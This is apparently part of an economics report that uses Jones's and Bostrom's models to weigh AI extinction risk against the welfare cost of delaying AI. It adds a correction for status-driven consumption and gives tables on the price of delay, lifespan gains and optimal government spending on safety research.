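Suppose society will adopt the AI anyway and is considering whether to wait a year. If it waits, consumption grows by 2% that year instead of 10%, and by 10% a year afterwards. This leaves consumption about 8% lower in every later year than without the delay.

With log utility, an 8% loss lowers welfare by 0.08 years of consumption in each of those years. At a total discount rate of 2%, the average year of the future with AI is worth 11 on the same scale. Waiting is therefore as bad as an extinction risk of 0.08/11, or 0.73 percentage points. Delay is worthwhile if a year of safety research lowers the risk by more than that.

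With a positional share, the price is

price of a year's delay = (1 − α) × (g − g₀) / w

where g is growth with AI, g₀ is growth without it and w is the value of the average future year with AI. At a share of 0.4, the 8% loss costs only 0.048 a year and the average future year is worth 9, so the price is 0.53 points. At a share of 1 the price is zero, and any reduction in risk justifies the wait. (All the prices of delay in this section are original calculations.)

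A share of 0.4 removes 40% of the value of growth but lowers the price of delay by only 27%, because the years that delay might save are also worth less (9 instead of 11).

These figures apply when the risk is already small. With a larger risk, waiting has a second benefit, because everyone gets one more safe year before facing the danger. The table shows how much this matters and what fraction of the risk a year of research would have to remove.

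| Extinction risk if society adopts AI today | Price of a year's delay, α = 0 | Price of a year's delay, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.71 points (71% of the risk) | 0.51 points (51%) |
| 5% | 0.64 points (13%) | 0.44 points (9%) |
| 10% | 0.55 points (5.5%) | 0.35 points (3.5%) |
| 20% | 0.36 points (1.8%) | 0.16 points (0.8%) |

To favor delay, someone who puts the catastrophic risk at 1% needs to believe that researchers can remove most of it in a year, while someone who puts it at 10% needs to believe they can remove only about a twentieth. Both need less progress if they discount status gains, but their disagreement about the risk matters far more than the discount.

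The rules that Amodei proposed would cause a delay of much less than a year. Lifland estimates how long each would delay the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, the milestone that seems to match the start of fast growth in Jones's model most closely. The estimates are medians of wide ranges and are based on the assumption that the waiting period applies to every improvement in the models.

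| Proposal | Estimated delay | Price, α = 0 | Price, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic is trying | 4 weeks | 0.06 points | 0.04 points |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 3.5 to 5 months | 0.21 to 0.30 points | 0.16 to 0.22 points |
| "An extra year" | 1 year | 0.73 points | 0.53 points |

Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland's modelling suggests that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's research continues. By the same arithmetic, the loss from those two or three days is less than 0.01 points.

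The short delays seem worthwhile with or without the correction, if companies use the time well. In Gan's scenario, putting safety research first lowers the chance of losing control by 67 percentage points.

The correction could matter more for the long slowdown that Lifland favours. If ten years of slower growth removed the risk completely and nothing else went wrong in the meantime, the slowdown would be worthwhile if the original risk was above 6.6% with no positional share, or above 4.8% with a share of 0.4. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. At 10%, the slowdown would be worthwhile whether or not status gains were discounted, but at 5% it would be worthwhile only with the discount, and then only narrowly.

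### Longer lives

A slower pace may also postpone medical progress. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Longer lives, like relief from back pain, mostly keep their value when everyone gets them, so discounting status gains does little to reduce it. This is the strongest reason to doubt that a positional share makes the losses from delay small.

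Jones also considers a case in which AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. This raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29.0% with a curvature of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with a curvature of 3. Curvature hardly affects the new figures because people are accepting a risk of death in exchange for a lower death rate, and Jones describes the two as being in the same units.

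Most of the increase in acceptable risk would remain even if every gain in consumption were status. At a positional share of 1, a year of life stays worth 6 however rich society gets. The planner discounts at 2%, which includes the 1% death rate, so a stream of 6 a year is worth 300. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5% and raises the stream's value to 400. A 25% risk of losing the 400 leaves an expected value of 300, so the acceptable risk is 25%. At a share of 0.4, the acceptable risk is about 28% if society's curvature is 2.

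If AI also lengthens lives, avoiding a year's delay justifies some extinction risk even at a share of 1. With log utility, the justified risk is now 1.13 percentage points at a share of 0, 0.98 at 0.4 and 0.50 at 1. The last figure is 0.50 because 1% of people die during a year of waiting instead of 0.5%, and Jones treats those extra deaths as equivalent to a 0.5% chance that everyone dies.

A share of 0.4 therefore lowers the price of delay by only 13%, about half as much as before. To be worthwhile, a ten-year slowdown that removed all the risk would now require a starting risk above 10.3% with no positional share, or above 8.9% with a share of 0.4. If the AI researchers' higher figure of 10% is right, the correction again narrowly changes whether the slowdown is worthwhile.

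#### Who gets the extra years

Jones's planner adds up the well-being of everyone alive in each year and assumes the birth rate stays the same. When fewer people die, the population grows faster forever, and the planner counts the additional people as a benefit.

Jones argues that this isn't important. He imagines a world in which the same number of people are born each year and everyone lives for a fixed time. Doubling their lifespans doubles the eventual population, and a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50% to achieve that.

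The example removes the endless population growth, but it still ends with twice as many people. If births instead fall as much as deaths, the population is the same with and without AI, and Jones's planner gains nothing from the longer lives. The acceptable risk goes back to 4.9% at a curvature of 2, and to zero if all consumption gains are status.

A person alive today gains the extra years whatever happens to the birth rate. If she discounts the future by 1% a year out of impatience and has a 1% chance of dying each year, she gets exactly Jones's numbers, including the 25%. So the lifespan result is fairly secure as a description of what people alive now stand to gain, but whether it holds for the total welfare of all generations depends on how many children people have.

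Lower discounting makes this dependence stronger. In Jones's example with very little discounting and infinite consumption, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk at a curvature of 2 from 3.1% to 91.2%. The acceptable risk would still be 91% with a positional share of 1, so nearly all of the tolerance for risk comes from the growing population rather than the infinite consumption.

#### When the cures arrive

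Jones also assumes that the death rate halves on the day society adopts the AI. Researchers would still need to test drugs, factories to make them, and doctors to reach patients. The table shows the effect of a gap between adoption and the lower death rate. It uses a positional share of 1, so only the lifespan gains count.

| Years until the death rate halves | Acceptable risk | Price of a year's delay |
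|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 points |
| 10 | 21% | 0.43 points |
| 20 | 18% | 0.37 points |
| 50 | 11% | 0.22 points |

Amodei's forecast of 5 to 10 years would make little difference. A gap of several decades would more than halve the price.

Medicine would presumably also improve without advanced AI. If the death rate would have halved anyway in 50 years, the acceptable risk in the first row falls from 25% to 16%, because AI only brings the improvement forward. But the price of a one-year delay stays at 0.50 points, because society adopts the AI in either case and waiting a year still means a year of avoidable deaths.

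It matters more whether the delayed AI is the AI that would find the cures. Amodei's proposed waiting period restricts the use of new models to build better ones, but hospitals and drug companies could keep using existing models. If those are good enough for most medical research, a slowdown would postpone few cures, and the price of delay would be closer to 0.53 points than 0.98. If the cures need a much more capable system, the higher figure applies.

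#### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a stronger case for accepting risk. He considers only people who already exist and asks what would maximise their life expectancy. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it.

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, so they would live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would then raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

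The 97% limit depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Few people would trade 40 fairly secure years for a 4% chance of 1,400, even though the gamble gives more years on average. At the 3% discount rate Bostrom uses in a later example, the limit for a now-or-never choice falls to 44% by this report's calculation. His later models also let each additional year count for less.

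A positional share has little effect on any of these limits. Suppose AI also makes life twice as good, entirely through higher consumption. At the 3% discount rate, the limit rises to 72%. If 40% of the improvement in consumption is a gain in status, life becomes 1.6 times as good and the limit is 65%. Without discounting, the two limits are 98.6% and 98.2%.

In Bostrom's model, which also allows for delay, launching immediately is usually best if the risk is low. If the risk is higher, the best delay is typically a few years. It is longest when safety research makes steady but fairly slow progress, because a short wait is enough if research is fast and waiting achieves little if it is very slow. A better life after the launch makes waiting less attractive, so removing status gains would lengthen the best delay. The change would be slight because the extra centuries of life dominate the result.

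The method I used for Jones's lifespans would

 put the price of a year's delay at 2.4 points in this setting, because a constant death rate that leaves people 40 years on average is 2.5% a year, and superintelligence would remove almost all of it. But most people alive today are decades from dying. By Bostrom's own count, 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population each year. Even a medicine that prevented nearly all of those deaths at once would therefore bring the lifespan part of the price to only about 0.7 points.

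Bostrom leaves future generations for later work. Including them would usually favour more caution, since extinction would prevent them from existing, while a delay of a few years would do them very little harm.

### Paying for safety together

Governments can also spend money on safety. Jones asks how much they should spend if companies are going to build advanced AI anyway. At the usual value of a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per capita. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when they faced a death risk of about 0.3%.

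In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years, and research can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year for the ten years, even if nobody cares about future generations. Jones isn't confident in these inputs, so he also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was tiny or research did little to reduce it.

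If a tax on everyone funds the research, no taxpayer falls behind the others. At a positional share of 0.4, avoiding the 1% risk is then worth $167,000 per person instead of $100,000.

Frank and Sunstein proposed this correction for safety regulation, and Kniesner and Viscusi reject it. For AI research, everyone would certainly pay together, but it is still disputed how much of the loss of status the $10 million value of a life already leaves out. If half of a worker's comparison group makes the same trade between pay and safety, the corrected figure is $133,000.

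The next table puts each position into Jones's spending model. The first row is his result and the others are original calculations.

| How to treat the value of life | Value of avoiding a 1% risk | Best annual spending |
|---|---|---|
| No correction (Jones's example, and Kniesner and Viscusi's view) | $100,000 | 15.8% of GDP |
| Share of 0.2, full correction | $125,000 | 18.2% |
| Share of 0.4, half of the comparison group makes the same choice | $133,000 | 18.9% |
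| Share of 0.4, full correction | $167,000 | 21.3% |
| Viscusi and Kniesner's wage estimates, at face value | $67,000 to $75,000 | 11.5% to 12.7% |

The full correction raises the value of safety by two-thirds but the optimal amount to spend on it by only about a third, because the first dollars go to the most useful research and each further dollar buys less. As spending rises, people also have less left to consume, so they miss each additional dollar more.

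The correction matters most where the case for spending is marginal. In Jones's example, the lowest risk that justifies any spending is about 0.24%, and it falls to 0.14% with a share of 0.4 and the full correction.

A full correction at 0.4 implies a value of life of $16.7 million, above the $15 million at the top of the range in Jones's simulations. Economists who accept Frank and Sunstein's argument would need a wider range. Those who reject it would still get a high spending estimate, because the spending in even the lowest row of the table is about three times what the United States gave up during Covid-19.

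### The correction beside the other unknowns

The table below compares a positional share of 0.4 with changes to the other main assumptions in Jones's second model. The baseline is log utility, 10% growth and a small initial risk, and each row changes only the assumptions listed in it. Where curvature is above 1, society's curvature stays fixed.

| Assumption | Acceptable risk, α = 0 | Acceptable risk, α = 0.4 | Price of a year's delay, α = 0 | Price of a year's delay, α = 0.4 |
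|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 36% | 27% | 0.73 points | 0.53 points |
| Curvature of 2 | 4.9% | 3.1% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Curvature of 3 | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| AI brings 5% growth | 18% | 12% | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Extinction risk of 10% | 36% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Death rate halves | 59% | 51% | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Death rate halves, curvature of 2 | 29% | 28% | 0.65 | 0.60 |

A positional share of 0.4 lowers the price of delay by about a quarter, roughly as much as raising the initial risk from near zero to 10%. Moving from log utility to a curvature of 2 lowers it by almost three-quarters, and halving the death rate raises it by more than half. The correction for status is therefore large enough to include, but getting the curvature or the medical benefits wrong will cause a larger error than ignoring status.

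The correction also depends on whether the curvature of 2 is the individual's or society's. If it is the individual's, a share of 0.4 lowers the price of delay only from 0.20 to 0.18 points in the ratio form, and raises it to 0.32 in the difference form.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer a year of research would make AI, which the table can't show. Suppose utility is logarithmic and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. If a year of research removes a tenth of that risk, or 1 percentage point, the delay is worthwhile whether or not status gains are discounted, even if AI would also halve the death rate. If it removes only a fiftieth, or 0.2 points, the delay isn't worthwhile in any of these cases. Discounting status gains changes the answer only when a year of research removes between 0.35 and 0.55 points, or between 0.79 and 0.95 points if AI would also halve the death rate.
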